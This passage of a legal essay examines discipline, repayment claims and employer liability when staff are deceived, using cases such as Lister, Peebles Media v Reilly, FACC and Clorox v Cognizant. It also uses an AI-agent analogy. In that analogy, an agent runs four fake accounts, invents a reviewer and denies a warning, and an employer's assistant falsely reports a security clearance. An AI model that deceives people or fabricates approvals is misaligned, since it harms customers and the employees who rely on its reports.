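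Warning signs count against an employee who could have seen them at the time. This is likely to matter more as AI-written messages improve, because they will often lack the bad grammar and clumsy formatting that investigators like to point to afterwards. The remaining signs are in the request itself, such as a new bank account, a demand for secrecy, or a refusal to talk on the phone. A colleague's question about the request is also a warning, and perhaps the hardest to justify ignoring.

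Knowingly skipping a check is probably the most damaging fact against an employee. It separates Hind from Smith fairly well, but not perfectly, because Smith also got around a control by having her colleague sign the form when she knew that the preparer and the authoriser were supposed to be different people. Asbury accepted that Smith had not acted wilfully, since she wrongly believed that nobody outside the branch could authorise the payment. Hind had no comparable misunderstanding. He knew how to check a payment and decided not to check his managing director's.

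Tribunals can consider the employer's own conduct, including training, workload and existing controls. Asbury distinguished facts that make the mistake less serious, such as missing training or pressure that the employer created, from facts about the employee's life, such as long service or poor job prospects. Facts about the employee's life can make dismissal too harsh even for a serious mistake. Showing that the mistake was less serious helps the employee more, because it can remove the justification for dismissal altogether. Workload only helps if it plausibly caused the mistake, as Hind found.

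The employee's conduct afterwards also has some effect. The Maltese controller's quick report to the bank counted in his favour, and Smith's remorse counted in hers. But her manager had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same meeting. He told the Commission that he might have considered a lesser penalty if she had shown that she understood what she should have done. Asbury pointed out that, by the manager's own account, he had never asked her.

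### Applying this to the release engineer

None of the published rulings in these four cases involves code or an AI system, so what follows is by analogy. The engineer read four messages, looked over the change and approved it. Deciding what goes into a release is the core of the engineer's job, which puts the engineer closer to Hind than to Smith. The company will also point out that all four accounts belonged to strangers and that one of them was pressing for a release that day.

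Much then depends on facts the example leaves open. Suppose the company requires only that a release engineer review each change, and this engineer did so but missed well-hidden malware. An investigator with the login records may easily see that the same agent ran all four accounts, but the engineer could not see that on the screen. Treating it as a warning sign would be unfair, for the same reason that it was unfair to treat the hidden email data as one in Smith's case. Summary dismissal looks very hard to justify on these facts.

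Suppose instead that the rules required a security scan before every release, and the engineer knew this but skipped the scan because the fourth account said users were stuck. This is much nearer to Hind. The company could argue that the engineer put a stranger's convenience above a control meant to protect customers. The engineer would have a stronger defence if managers had routinely tolerated skipped scans when a release was late, or if the scan took six hours and the company expected fixes within two. Even if the scan would have missed the malware, the company could still say it had lost trust in someone who ignored the rule.

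An engineer who approves the code despite a public warning, like the student's in the AISI incident, resembles an employee who pays an invoice after the finance manager has asked what it is for. But the agent might have answered the warning with a convincing denial, as it did to the student, and a fair investigation would have to consider any such reply the engineer had read.

One argument for dismissal is that the company employs a release engineer partly to protect its customers from outsiders who lie, so persuasive lies are an ordinary hazard of the job. The company can say that someone will have to make the same decision again and that it no longer trusts this engineer's judgment, without claiming that the engineer is dishonest or foolish. It could also cite the American university study, in which people who had clicked on one phishing email were more likely than others to click on the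 next. Taking away the engineer's power to approve releases might leave little of the job, which is roughly what Smith's manager argued when he rejected alternatives to dismissal. In England, the company needs to show only that dismissal was one of the reasonable options.

The engineer can reply that dismissal punishes one person for a weakness that the company built into its process. The agent had invented the corroboration that a careful reviewer would look for. If a single approval can still send code to every customer, replacing the engineer will leave the company about as exposed to the same attack. The evidence on repeat clicks is also weaker support for dismissal than it first appears, because most people who had clicked did not click on the next email, and some of the difference may come from jobs that involve opening more messages. Asbury saw no reason to think that Smith would repeat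 her mistake after such serious consequences. Dismissal may also make colleagues who see it slower to report their own mistakes.

The engineer's argument seems stronger if the company had no independent check. A warning and a change to the release process would then be a proportionate response, but an English tribunal might not overturn a dismissal with notice, because some reasonable employers would probably still dismiss an engineer over a mistake so close to the core of the job. If the engineer chose to skip a workable check, the company's argument seems stronger. A tribunal would probably uphold dismissal with notice, and dismissal without notice would be at least arguable.

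Discipline short of dismissal is much easier to defend. Asbury would have accepted strong censure and several restrictions on Smith's work. A demotion or pay cut needs more care, because the contract may not allow it and an employee who resigns over it may be able to claim that the employer in effect dismissed them.

### When the employer supplied the assistant

The balance shifts towards the employee if the deception came from the employer's own AI assistant. Suppose the company told its engineers to use the assistant, and one of them approves a change because the assistant falsely reported that security had cleared it. How a tribunal would treat this is an open question, and the four cases help only indirectly.

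The engineer would mainly argue that relying on the assistant was part of following instructions. In the other cases, most of the warning signs came from a message's unfamiliar origin or an unusual request. Here the message arrives during normal work, through a tool the employer chose, and reports the kind of thing the tool is meant to report. An employer that wants its staff to be suspicious of such messages has to tell them which ones, because an engineer who verifies everything the assistant writes gains little from having it.

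In the closest parallel, Smith searched the bank's internal database for the right procedure before completing the payment form, and the page it returned did not mention phoning the customer. "If Support Point said to call him," she told the Commission, "I would have called him." Other pages did require staff to identify customers by phone, and she knew of that requirement in general. Asbury did not treat the search as a full excuse, since the red flags should have made Smith stop whatever the page contained. But she gave weight to the fact that the progress-payment procedure the bank accused Smith of breaching was meant for trained lenders and did not quite fit her situation. An employee who relies on a wrong answer from an employer's tool therefore has grounds for mitigation, though perhaps not a complete defence.

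Many employers will have a policy stating that staff remain responsible for anything they approve with an assistant's help. This probably helps the employer less than the employer hopes, because it doesn't specify what the engineer should do differently when busy. The employer may also have undermined the policy by setting targets that staff could meet only by trusting the assistant. This pressure comes from the employer, so on Asbury's approach it would make the mistake itself less serious. A specific instruction is far more useful, such as one that nobody may release code without opening the security team's own record of the clearance.

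If the company had given that instruction, and opening the record took a few seconds, the engineer would have some difficulty defending the decision to rely on the assistant's word. So would an engineer who knew that the assistant had invented clearances before. It would then matter whether the engineer had reported the earlier inventions and whether anyone at the company had done anything about them.

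## When the deceived employee must pay for the loss

Dismissing the release engineer doesn't recover the $1 million. A company that has compensated its customers may want the engineer to repay it, just as a company that has paid a fraudster may want repayment from the employee who sent the money. English and Scottish law allow both claims in principle.

The rule comes from an accident in January 1949, when a driver named Lister reversed a lorry in a private yard and injured his father, who worked for the same company. The father won £1,600 and costs from the company, which was vicariously liable for the son's negligence. The company's insurers paid, then sued the son in the company's name without asking the company. Insurers can do this through subrogation, which lets them take over the legal claims of a customer they have paid.

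The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the son in *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage Co Ltd*, reported in 1957. All five judges held that his contract required him to take reasonable care and that he had failed to do so. They ruled three to two that the contract contained no unwritten promise that the employer's insurance would protect him. Viscount Simonds said that courts ignore whether either side has insurance when they decide what one owes the other. Commercial Motor's *Lords Reject Lorry Driver's Appeal* reported that the company held two policies, one on the vehicle and one for its liability to employees. The son therefore had to repay a loss that his employer had insured against.

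The government asked a committee whether letting employers recover losses from careless employees would damage relations at work. In the Ministry of Labour and National Service's *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959), the committee called the problem theoretical rather than practical. Employers expected some carelessness and did not think it right to charge staff for it. If the carelessness was serious, they usually dismissed the person and took no further action. The committee found only a handful of exceptions, including a crane driver whom a court had ordered to pay £110 at £1 a month, which would have taken more than nine years.

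Insurers had meanwhile made a "gentleman's agreement" not to sue an employee for injuring a colleague unless the employer consented. That agreement does not cover an employee who pays a fraudster or sends malware to customers. In 1973 a contractor that had indemnified Ford tried to sue Ford's careless employee in Ford's name, and the Court of Appeal stopped it. But the court had no power to overrule *Lister*, and a Scottish judge relied on *Lister* in 2019.

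### The credit controller and the missing £107,984

Patricia Reilly was the credit controller at Peebles Media Group in Glasgow, and her main job was to chase customers for unpaid bills. Her line manager, whom the judgment calls CC, made payments for the company. CC had come back to work after a stroke that affected her memory and speech. The managing director, Yvonne Bremner, had asked Reilly to support CC, but nobody had written down what Reilly could and couldn't do.

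On Friday 9 October 2015, while Bremner was travelling to Tenerife, Reilly got an email in Bremner's name asking for a quick payment of £24,800. She saw that the payee's name was misspelt, looked for the right one on the companies register, and left Bremner a voicemail that mentioned a payment. She then gave the details to CC, who didn't recognise the payee either but made the payment in about two minutes, clicking past the bank's fraud warning. Bremner saw the missed call that evening and did not ring back.

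By Monday CC was on holiday too. The fraudster asked for another £75,200, and Reilly logged in with CC's details after CC had confirmed a PIN by text. The bank's website warned of emails that impersonate company directors, in a message the judge said "could have been written for this transaction". Reilly clicked past the warning, as she had seen CC do. When the payment failed, she rang the company's relationship manager at the bank, who told her she had no authority to use the system. She passed this on to the person she thought was Bremner, took the reply as an instruction to keep trying, and got the payment through after about two hours.

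On Tuesday she made two more payments, of £56,750 and £36,500. She funded them by moving money into the current account from the company's invoice financing account. The bank's fraud team thought the day's activity was suspicious and rang the office. Reilly confirmed that she had made the payments, and the relationship manager let them go through. The part-time finance director uncovered the fraud when she came in on Thursday.

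The fraudster had taken £193,250, of which the bank recovered £85,266. The company dismissed Reilly, demoted CC, and sued Reilly for the remaining £107,984. Devereux Chambers' *Employee Fraud*, a barrister's commentary, suggests that hostility between Bremner and Reilly may explain why the company took such an unusual step, but the judge declined to go into it.

Lord Summers (2019), in *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly*, accepted that an employee might be careless enough with an employer's money to have to repay it, but he rejected almost every allegation against Reilly. Responsibility for the first payment had passed to CC when Reilly gave her the details. CC had not found the request suspicious, so the judge was wary of clues the company noticed only afterwards, such as the use of Bremner's full name at the end of the emails. He held that a junior employee who barely understood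 the system could, to some extent, follow her superior's example in responding to the warnings. CC had knowingly let her use the login, and the bank had not clearly told her to stop.

He also thought reading the warning would have made no difference, because Reilly was alone in the office and the two people she might have asked were away. This seems generous to her. The warning advised extra checks before paying a new payee on emailed instructions. Reilly had already rung Bremner's mobile once and could have rung it again, or she could have told the bank manager on the phone that her instructions had come by email. Another judge could reasonably have found a breach of contract at this point.

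The judge did find one breach, which neither side had argued. Reilly had moved money between the accounts without asking first. Nobody had told her to do so, not even the fraudster, and the judge did not believe her when she said that CC had. But the company still could not recover its loss, because contract damages cover only loss that arises from a breach in the usual course of things. The judge called this loss "exceptional and unnatural", since Reilly knew nothing of the fraud. He added that if she had sought approval, she would have emailed the person she took for Bremner, and the fraudster would have agreed. If he was wrong about that, asking would have prevented the final two payments, of which about £73,550 remained unrecovered.

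The judge's argument about the usual course of things is open to question, because companies restrict transfers between accounts partly so that one deceived person can't empty all of them. English courts may find the ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### FACC and its former chief executive

FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, lost far more and sued executives above the deceived employee. On 22 December 2015, a team leader in its accounts department received an email in the name of the chief executive, Walter Stephan. It praised her discretion, described a secret takeover, and told her to discuss it only by email. She checked the address behind the sender's name, as the company had instructed staff a month earlier, and found one that seemed to belong to Austria's financial regulator. A man calling himself Professor Nürnberger rang the same day. After 92 emails, she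 had sent about €54 million, some of it from a credit line she drew on using a forged authorisation.

FACC's rules required two people for every transfer. In practice, the team leader kept all the bank cards and their PIN codes in one folder and could pay alone. Her manager knew this, but the courts found that the directors did not.

FACC dismissed its finance chief, Minfen Gu, and then Stephan, who it said had "severely violated his duties", according to an AFP report quoted in *Austrian Firm Fires CEO After $56-million Business Email Compromise Scam* (Dissent, 2016). It also sued them both. The claim against Stephan began at €10 million and grew to €41.9 million. A trial court rejected it in 2019. In 2020 an appeal court upheld that decision for the original €10 million but sent the rest back for trial. In August 2021 Austria's Supreme Court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2021), refused to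 take the case further. Its ruling covered only the €10 million, but the same reasoning would probably defeat the rest of the claim too.

Under Austrian law, a director facing such a claim must prove that he took proper care, a harder rule for the defendant than the one Reilly faced. But he is liable only for his own failure to organise and supervise, not for every mistake an employee makes. Gu was responsible for payments and had told the other directors that the two-person rule was in force. Stephan had no reason to doubt her, and the court thought it too much to expect him to investigate a colleague's department out of general distrust. It contrasted his case with an earlier one in which a director had to pay because he knew that a bookkeeper was making transfers alone and let her continue.

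FACC also argued that Stephan should have reacted to four crude payment requests that Gu had received in his name that autumn. The court replied that Gu had spotted them at once, and that there was no evidence that such an elaborate fraud was known in German-speaking countries before the end of 2015. That defence is weaker now, since no finance department can still claim never to have heard of fake-executive fraud. A director might still be able to use it, at least for the next few years, if an AI agent began the deception without being told to, but no court has decided this.

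The outcome of the case against Gu is less clear. Reuters reported in 2019, without giving the reasons, that a court had already dismissed it. Yet the Oberster Gerichtshof wrote in 2021 that a claim against her was pending abroad, and CERHA HEMPEL's *Directors' liability on the occasion of Fake President Fraud*, a law firm's summary, also described the case as undecided. Stephan's victory therefore doesn't establish that the director in charge of payments had done enough. FACC's *Fake President Incident* reports that the company recovered €10.8 million of the money in March 2025 from Chinese accounts that the authorities had frozen nine years earlier.

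### Rules that limit what an employee owes

Stephan was a director, and several European countries are kinder to ordinary employees. In Austria an employee owes nothing for an excusable slip, and a court can reduce the bill for more serious carelessness. German labour courts have developed a scale that depends on the degree of fault:

- Slight negligence, such as an understandable slip, costs the employee nothing.
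- For ordinary negligence, the court divides the loss between employee and employer. It considers the employee's pay, the size of the loss, how risky the work was, and whether the employer could have insured against it.
- Gross negligence means ignoring a precaution that would have been obvious to anyone in that position. The employee usually owes the whole loss, but the court can reduce the sum if it is far out of proportion to their pay.
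- An employee who intended the harm owes everything. Deliberately breaking a rule isn't enough if the employee trusted that nothing would go wrong.

The employer must prove that the employee was at fault. If an outsider sues the employee directly, the employer must cover its share under the scale. The reasoning is that the employer organises the work and profits from it, so it should bear most of the work's risk.

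A 2010 case gives an idea of how much courts reduce the amount an employee owes. A part-time cleaner at a medical practice tried to silence an alarm on an MRI scanner, pressed the wrong button and shut down the magnet, which cost tens of thousands of euros. Germany's Federal Labour Court accepted that she had been grossly negligent but upheld an award against her of €3,840, a year's pay.

France goes further and makes employees compensate their employer only for *faute lourde*, which requires an intention to harm the employer. An employee who sends money to a fraudster, honestly believing that the boss has asked for it, has no such intention, although the employer may still be able to dismiss them.

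American law limits an employer's power to dock an employee's pay for a loss more than its power to sue the employee. Federal law forbids an employer to deduct a business loss from pay if this takes the employee below the minimum wage. An employer that docks a salaried engineer for a loss may also lose the right to treat the engineer as exempt from overtime. New York bars deductions for the employer's losses altogether. In England, an employer can generally make such a deduction if the contract allows it or the employee agreed in writing beforehand, so the employer may not have to sue to recover the loss.

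These rules govern what an employer may deduct from wages, and an employer that cannot deduct the money may still be able to sue for it. Section 2802 of California's Labor Code also requires employers to indemnify employees for losses they necessarily incur as a direct result of doing their jobs, and employees cannot waive this right. The section is most useful when outsiders sue the employee. It helps less when the employer sues, and another section of the code makes employees liable to their employers for a "culpable degree of negligence".

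### What the release engineer would owe

No ruling described here involves an AI system, so the table applies these rules by analogy. It assumes that the company has compensated its customers for the $1 million and wants the engineer to repay it.

| Place | The engineer reviewed the code properly and missed well-hidden malware | The engineer knowingly skipped a required scan that would have caught it |
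|---|---|---|
| England and Scotland | Nothing | Up to the whole $1 million |
| Germany | Nothing | A share, or more if the negligence was gross, probably reduced in view of the engineer's pay |
| France | Nothing | Nothing, without an intention to harm the company |
| California | Nothing | Depends on whether the negligence was "culpable" |

The engineer in the right-hand column could not rely much on Reilly's case. A security scan exists to stop malicious code from reaching customers, so the customers' loss is the natural result of skipping it. The engineer's best defence in England would be to show that the scan would have missed the malware anyway.

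Reilly's case helps the engineer more if a manager taught them the shortcut. Summers accepted that Reilly could follow CC's example in going past the fraud warnings, and an engineer who had watched senior colleagues release code without a scan could make the same argument. A false clearance from the employer's own AI assistant would also help the engineer, as it would in challenging a dismissal. A German court could reach a similar result by reducing the engineer's share of the loss to reflect the company's decision to let one person release code to every customer.

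### Whether the threat of repayment makes staff careful

The 1959 committee opposed a law that would free employees from liability altogether. It thought people at work should face the consequences of carelessness like everyone else, partly for safety. It also doubted whether executives and professionals needed protection, since they could afford their own insurance.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for shortcuts that people choose. An engineer deciding whether to skip a six-hour scan can weigh the risk of having to pay for the consequences. The argument is much weaker when deception succeeds because the employee noticed nothing wrong, since people can't choose to notice. The phishing trials tested training and warnings, not the threat of repayment, so we can only guess whether that threat makes employees more careful.

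The size of the losses weakens the argument further. Pathé's Dutch finance director earned about €13,500 a month, so the €19.2 million his company lost was about 119 years of his salary. If the release engineer earns $150,000 a year, $1 million is nearly seven years' pay before tax. Increasing a debt beyond what someone could ever repay doesn't make it more of a threat, so owing $1 million probably frightens most engineers no more than owing $300,000, and losing the job is already a serious penalty. If employees had their own insurance, the company could collect more, but they would have less to fear from a claim. Insurance may even encourage employers to sue. The committee noted that one employer had sued its driver for over £9,000 solely to collect from the driver's insurers.

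The employer can spread a loss over many customers and years, and it can buy insurance, although the policy may exclude some deceptions. It also decides whether a second person must approve a release, and it would have less reason to pay for that check if it could reliably pass the loss to the engineer. Withers' *CEO impersonation fraud* (2020), a law firm's advice to employers, adds that the employee may have no money to pay, that a lawsuit can harm the company's reputation, and that colleagues may become less willing to admit mistakes.

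Personal liability is therefore easiest to justify where an employee knowingly bypassed a workable check, and even then only for a sum the employee could realistically pay. The German scale comes close to this, whereas *Lister* leaves English employees dependent mainly on their employers' reluctance to sue.

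## The employer's liability to outsiders who are harmed

The release engineer's company has a loss to recover from the engineer only if it had to compensate its customers, and it may not have had to. Customers who sue in negligence can argue that the company is vicariously liable for the engineer's negligence. They can also argue that the company was itself negligent in how it organised the work. Many will also have a contract with the company, which may give them more protection than negligence law does, or much less.

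### Liability through the employee

The company is vicariously liable only if the engineer committed a wrong, so its first defence is that the engineer took reasonable care. The customers can usually show easily that the engineer acted in the course of work, because approving releases is part of the job. That remains true if the engineer did the job badly by skipping a required scan.

However, breaking the company's rules is a wrong against its customers only if the engineer also owed them a duty of care. English courts hesitate to find that an employee personally owed such a duty to people who lost only money.

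A company that has already punished the engineer may find this defence awkward. To recover the $1 million from the engineer, it must argue that the engineer was negligent, which is what the customers need to prove. The customers could also use a dismissal letter that accuses the engineer of gross carelessness as evidence. The court would still decide for itself, and an employer can lose trust in someone without thinking that they wronged an outsider. But a company that expects claims from customers has a selfish reason to investigate before it blames anyone.

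### Liability for the employer's own arrangements

The company can be directly negligent even if the engineer did nothing wrong. American courts sometimes test a missing precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm that it would remove, and L is the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar considerations without the algebra.

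In the earlier illustration of 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 87% to 4% when a second approver checks separately. If the loss would be $1 million, the check is worth about $830,000. If the company expects only five attempts, the check is still worth about $94,000, enough to pay for many second reviews. These inputs are invented and no court will have numbers this precise, but they illustrate why a company would struggle to defend leaving out a cheap check against a large loss.

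Some gaps in an employer's safeguards are easier to excuse than others. A missing call-back rule is hard to defend because a phone call takes so little effort. Missing training is a weaker complaint because training achieved little in the phishing trials, unless it would have taught staff a definite rule. Giving one person too much access mainly affects the size of the loss. If the company sent each release to 1% of its customers and waited a day before sending it to the rest, it might cut a $1 million loss to $10,000, provided the malware was detected in that time.

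A written rule may not be enough, as FACC found with its two-person rule for transfers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, investigated nine companies that had fallen for fraudulent emails despite having controls such as set levels of authorisation for payments. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC says Cyber Breach may be Violation of Internal Controls* (2018), a law firm's summary, reports that the companies lost nearly $100 million in total, and one of them lost more than $45 million. The schemes were fairly unsophisticated, and some went on for months until the police or another outsider intervened.

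Federal law requires public companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that staff move money only with management's authorisation. The SEC considered whether the nine companies had broken this requirement, but decided against enforcement (Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues, *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*). It published a report in October 2018 instead, which *SEC Investigative Report on Cybersecurity Emphasizes Internal Controls* (Breheny, Lawrence and colleagues, 2018) describes as notice that the SEC intended to pursue similar conduct in future.

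The SEC therefore never established that any of the nine had broken the law. The accounting rules also exist to protect investors, and American courts have generally not let private claimants sue under them. The report is more useful to a customer as evidence of what a large company should have known by the end of 2018.

### The wire that a back office stopped

A second check apparently worked in a New York criminal case. *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (Department of Justice, November 2026) announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. Prosecutors allege that the men and their associates used AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers, and that they took about $129 million from companies. Police arrested all three in Europe, and the United States has requested their extradition. Prosecutors have not yet proved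 the allegations in court.

ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes the method set out in the indictment. The fraudsters asked an employee to help with a confidential deal, and imitated the chief executive's voice or image on calls. They then referred the employee to a lawyer at a large firm and, posing as that lawyer, eventually gave instructions for the payment. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, a commentary by Brinsa that quotes the indictment, adds that they generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who looked one up would find a genuine person. Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script for employees who asked whether any colleague had signed the confidentiality agreement. The scripted answer was that the chief executive had expected the question and nobody else had signed yet. The fraudsters thus supplied the corroboration themselves and made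 it awkward to look for any other, much as the agent did with its four accounts in the release-engineer example.

In October 2024, the group contacted an employee at a New York investment bank, who authorised a wire. The group sought about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped the payment. Brinsa notes that prosecutors describe the back office's intervention in half a sentence and don't explain the reason for it. About a month later, a Rhode Island bank allegedly lost $2,684,580 to the same method.

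Both employees believed the fraudsters, but only the Rhode Island bank lost money. The New York bank may have had a better process, or its back office may have been lucky. The published accounts do not describe the Rhode Island bank's controls, so the two processes cannot be compared. Still, the example shows that a colleague can stop a payment after the person with authority has approved it. This would help a negligence claimant answer a company that says no practical check could have prevented the loss.

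### When the deceiver's act breaks the chain

Customers also have to prove that the missing safeguard would probably have prevented their loss, and they may be unable to prove this about a second signature. In the earlier table, a second approver who read the same messages had only an even chance of catching what the first had missed, and customers have to show a better than even chance. The company can therefore argue that the agent would have deceived the second approver too. This argument does not work against a customer who says that the company needed an independent check.

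The company may then argue that the deceiver caused the loss. Lawyers use "intervening cause" for a later act that breaks the chain between the original carelessness and the harm. A third party's deliberate wrong often has this effect, but not if the risk of that wrong is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out to get wallpaper, and a thief took the client's jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason to lock the door was to keep thieves out.

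Similarly, a company needs call-backs and independent approvers because people lie to its staff, so it is not excused for lacking both just because someone lied. The result could be different if the company carelessly released an update that crashed its customers' computers, and a fraudster then rang the customers posing as its support desk. A court could more easily treat that fraud as a separate cause, because the company had failed to guard against crashes rather than fraud.

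Judges still disagree about when a company is liable for harm done by third parties. Stites & Harbison's *Automakers Potentially Liable for Stolen Cars* discusses a ruling under Ohio law by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The majority held that carmakers could be liable after thieves stole cars they had made, and noted that Ohio generally leaves foreseeability to the jury. Judge Eric Murphy dissented because Ohio courts had not treated such cases that way, and he regarded the thieves' negligent driving as an intervening cause.

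The deceived employee's approval is less likely to break the chain of causation. Butzel's *Sixth Circuit Says Computer Fraud Victim Has Coverage for His Loss* describes an insurer's argument that an emailed fraud had not "directly caused" a loss because the victim's staff had entered and approved the payment. The court rejected that argument, but it was interpreting the wording of an insurance policy, so the case supports the point only by analogy.

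It is an open question whether an AI agent's lie can be an intervening cause when no human told the agent to deceive. A deliberate wrong can break the chain of causation partly because a person freely chose to commit it and can take the blame. Software cannot take on blame in this way, so a court might treat the agent's messages more like a known hazard, which would make it harder for the employer to avoid liability. But the court could also treat the carelessness of the humans who deployed the agent as a further cause.

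### What AI incidents make foreseeable

Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable company would have known at the time. They usually ask whether the company could foresee the general kind of harm, not every detail of how it would happen. AI therefore changes little about whether a payment fraud is foreseeable. FACC's former chief executive could plead ignorance of such frauds, but a company no longer can, whether a human or an AI system wrote the email.

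Publicly documented AI incidents probably have more effect on which precautions are reasonable. Once a company knows that criminals can clone a chief executive's voice, it shouldn't accept a familiar voice on an incoming call as proof of who is calling. A software company that has read about the invented reviewer in the AISI incident has less excuse for relying on agreement among unknown accounts to check its code.

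The company can fairly reply that the AISI incident happened once, under unusual conditions, and that the attack failed. AISI itself had not thought it clearly necessary to tell its agents to leave real people alone. If specialists in dangerous AI behaviour did not foresee such an attack, an ordinary software company was hardly careless for missing it too before the report came out. That defence weakens with time, and it weakens faster for a company that runs AI agents than for a small business where nobody follows AI research. Even then, a reasonable company may ignore a very remote risk.

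The New York indictment contains only allegations, but a company can take precautions without waiting for a conviction. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) quotes the US attorney, Jamie McDonald, urging businesses "to consider how to best protect themselves". A company that loses a customer's money to the same kind of scheme in 2027 will probably have to explain how it responded to that warning.

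### The passwords that Cognizant's staff gave away

The closest case to the release engineer's is Clorox's pending lawsuit against Cognizant in California, because Cognizant employed the people whom an impostor deceived. Cognizant, an IT services company, ran a service desk for Clorox, which makes cleaning products. Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* reports that Cognizant's staff had to check callers' identities through a Clorox system before resetting a password. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk posing as an employee and got past the checks twice in one day. According to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the partial call transcripts in the lawsuit show staff handing over passwords without asking for even an employee number or a manager's name.

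Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably. In March 2026, a judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380 million lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). That decision does not establish whether Clorox's account of the calls is true.

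If Clorox's account is true, the facts are unusually good for a claimant, because a rule existed and the staff ignored it. Clorox stresses that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". An AI agent could make the same claim much harder to win. It might find the manager's name online, answer every question correctly, and get the password from staff who had followed the procedure. The claimant would then have to argue that the procedure was inadequate, and Clorox says it provided the procedures itself.

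### Payments that went to an impostor

Businesses have more often gone to court over who bears the loss when one pays an impostor posing as the other. In the Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), an Indiana car dealer had agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from an Ohio dealer for $736,225. A hacker in the email account of the seller's sales manager diverted the buyer's messages so that the manager would not see them. The hacker then asked the buyer to pay by wire transfer instead of check, to a Texas account in the name of a logistics company. The buyer paid, collected the cars and refused to pay again.

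The trial judge thought that both dealers had been negligent but ordered the buyer to pay, because the seller had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit reversed and sent the case back for a trial on how responsible each side was. Its opinion refers both to dividing the loss by comparative fault and to finding the party best able to prevent the fraud, which could produce quite different results. The opinion is also unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent.

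The court also discussed a 1945 case in which a 17-year-old posed as the attendant of a car park that had closed for the day, took a customer's keys and crashed her car. An Ohio appeals court held that the operator could be liable if it had carelessly let him look authorised and the customer had reasonably relied on that appearance. By analogy, a company that carelessly lets an attacker control its email account or AI assistant might be liable for false bank details that the attacker sends to a customer, even if no employee made a mistake. But the Sixth Circuit was unsure whether the car-park case still applied to a dispute like this one.

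In a more recent case, *Yangtze Railroad Fasteners International USA Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork Inc* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2026), the deceived employee's company lost. The company had bought from the same Maryland supplier for about 17 years. Emails from the supplier's usual address gave the company's office administrator details of a New Mexico account in the name of Lucille A. Tierney, whom she had never dealt with. Her boss sent the $44,806.70 payment, and neither of them phoned the supplier.

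The trial court ruled for the buyer, partly because several people had access to the supplier's email account. The appeals court reversed that decision in April 2026. It accepted that the buyer might reasonably have missed some oddities in the emails, but held that the buyer should at least have phoned before paying an unknown person. In the court's view, the buyer was in the best position to discover the fraud, even if the supplier's security was lax. The court expressly left open whether Ohio should adopt the "best position" rule, since the supplier had not challenged it.

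A payer who could have prevented the loss with a phone call does not always have to bear it. In a 2016 Virginia case that both courts discuss, a law firm wired a $63,000 settlement to a hacker who had taken over the opposing lawyer's email. That lawyer had learned two days earlier that somebody was trying to divert the money but had not warned the firm. The court held that the firm's clients did not have to pay again. An employer that does not warn others about a failed deception may therefore be liable when the next one succeeds against somebody else.

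### What the release engineer's customers could recover

Those payment disputes were contract claims between businesses that could each have phoned the other to check, so they apply to a negligence claim only by analogy. The release engineer's customers have a stronger case, because people who install an update usually have no practical way to inspect it. The company was plainly better placed than they were to prevent the loss.

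The table shows how the claims combine, assuming that the company and the engineer both owed the customers a duty of care and that the carelessness caused the loss.

| | The engineer took reasonable care | The engineer was careless |
|---|---|---|
| The company's process was reasonable | No liability in negligence | Vicarious liability |
| The company's process was careless | Direct negligence | Both |

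If the engineer reviewed the change properly and missed well-hidden malware, the customers have to rely on direct negligence. Their best argument is that one approval could send code to every customer. The company might answer that other companies of its size work the same way. That helps its defense but isn't conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless. The company might also show that the malware would have passed any affordable scan. The customers would then need to identify another safeguard that would have worked, such as a gradual release.

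If the engineer knowingly skipped a scan that would have caught the malware, vicarious liability becomes the simpler claim. Customers could add a direct negligence claim if managers had tolerated skipped scans. The vicarious claim would also be much easier if the engineer had ignored a public warning about the code.

If the company's own AI assistant deceives the employee, the customers would probably argue that the company was careless to allow a release with only the assistant's word that security had approved it. The company might have a claim against the assistant's developer, but that would not by itself defeat the customers' claim.

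The employer's contract with the outsider may matter more than any of this. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Firm Escapes Negligence Lawsuit Over Fraudster Theft* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Sixth Circuit rejected a client's negligence claim against an accounting firm that had sent more than $100,000 of the client's money to a fraudster. Under Michigan law, the client had to show that the firm owed it a duty separate from the contract, and the court found none. A commentary by Casemine suggests that the client sued only for negligence, not for breach of contract, because the contract sharply limited what the firm would have to pay.

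Software companies often limit their liability in the same way. If the release engineer's company has validly capped each customer's claim at a year's fees, customers who together lost $1 million may recover only a small part of it. The cap would not apply to someone who has no contract with the company, such as a person whose bank details the malware stole from a customer's computer, but that person would first have to persuade a court that the company owed them a duty of care.

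## Fraud law when the deceiver is software

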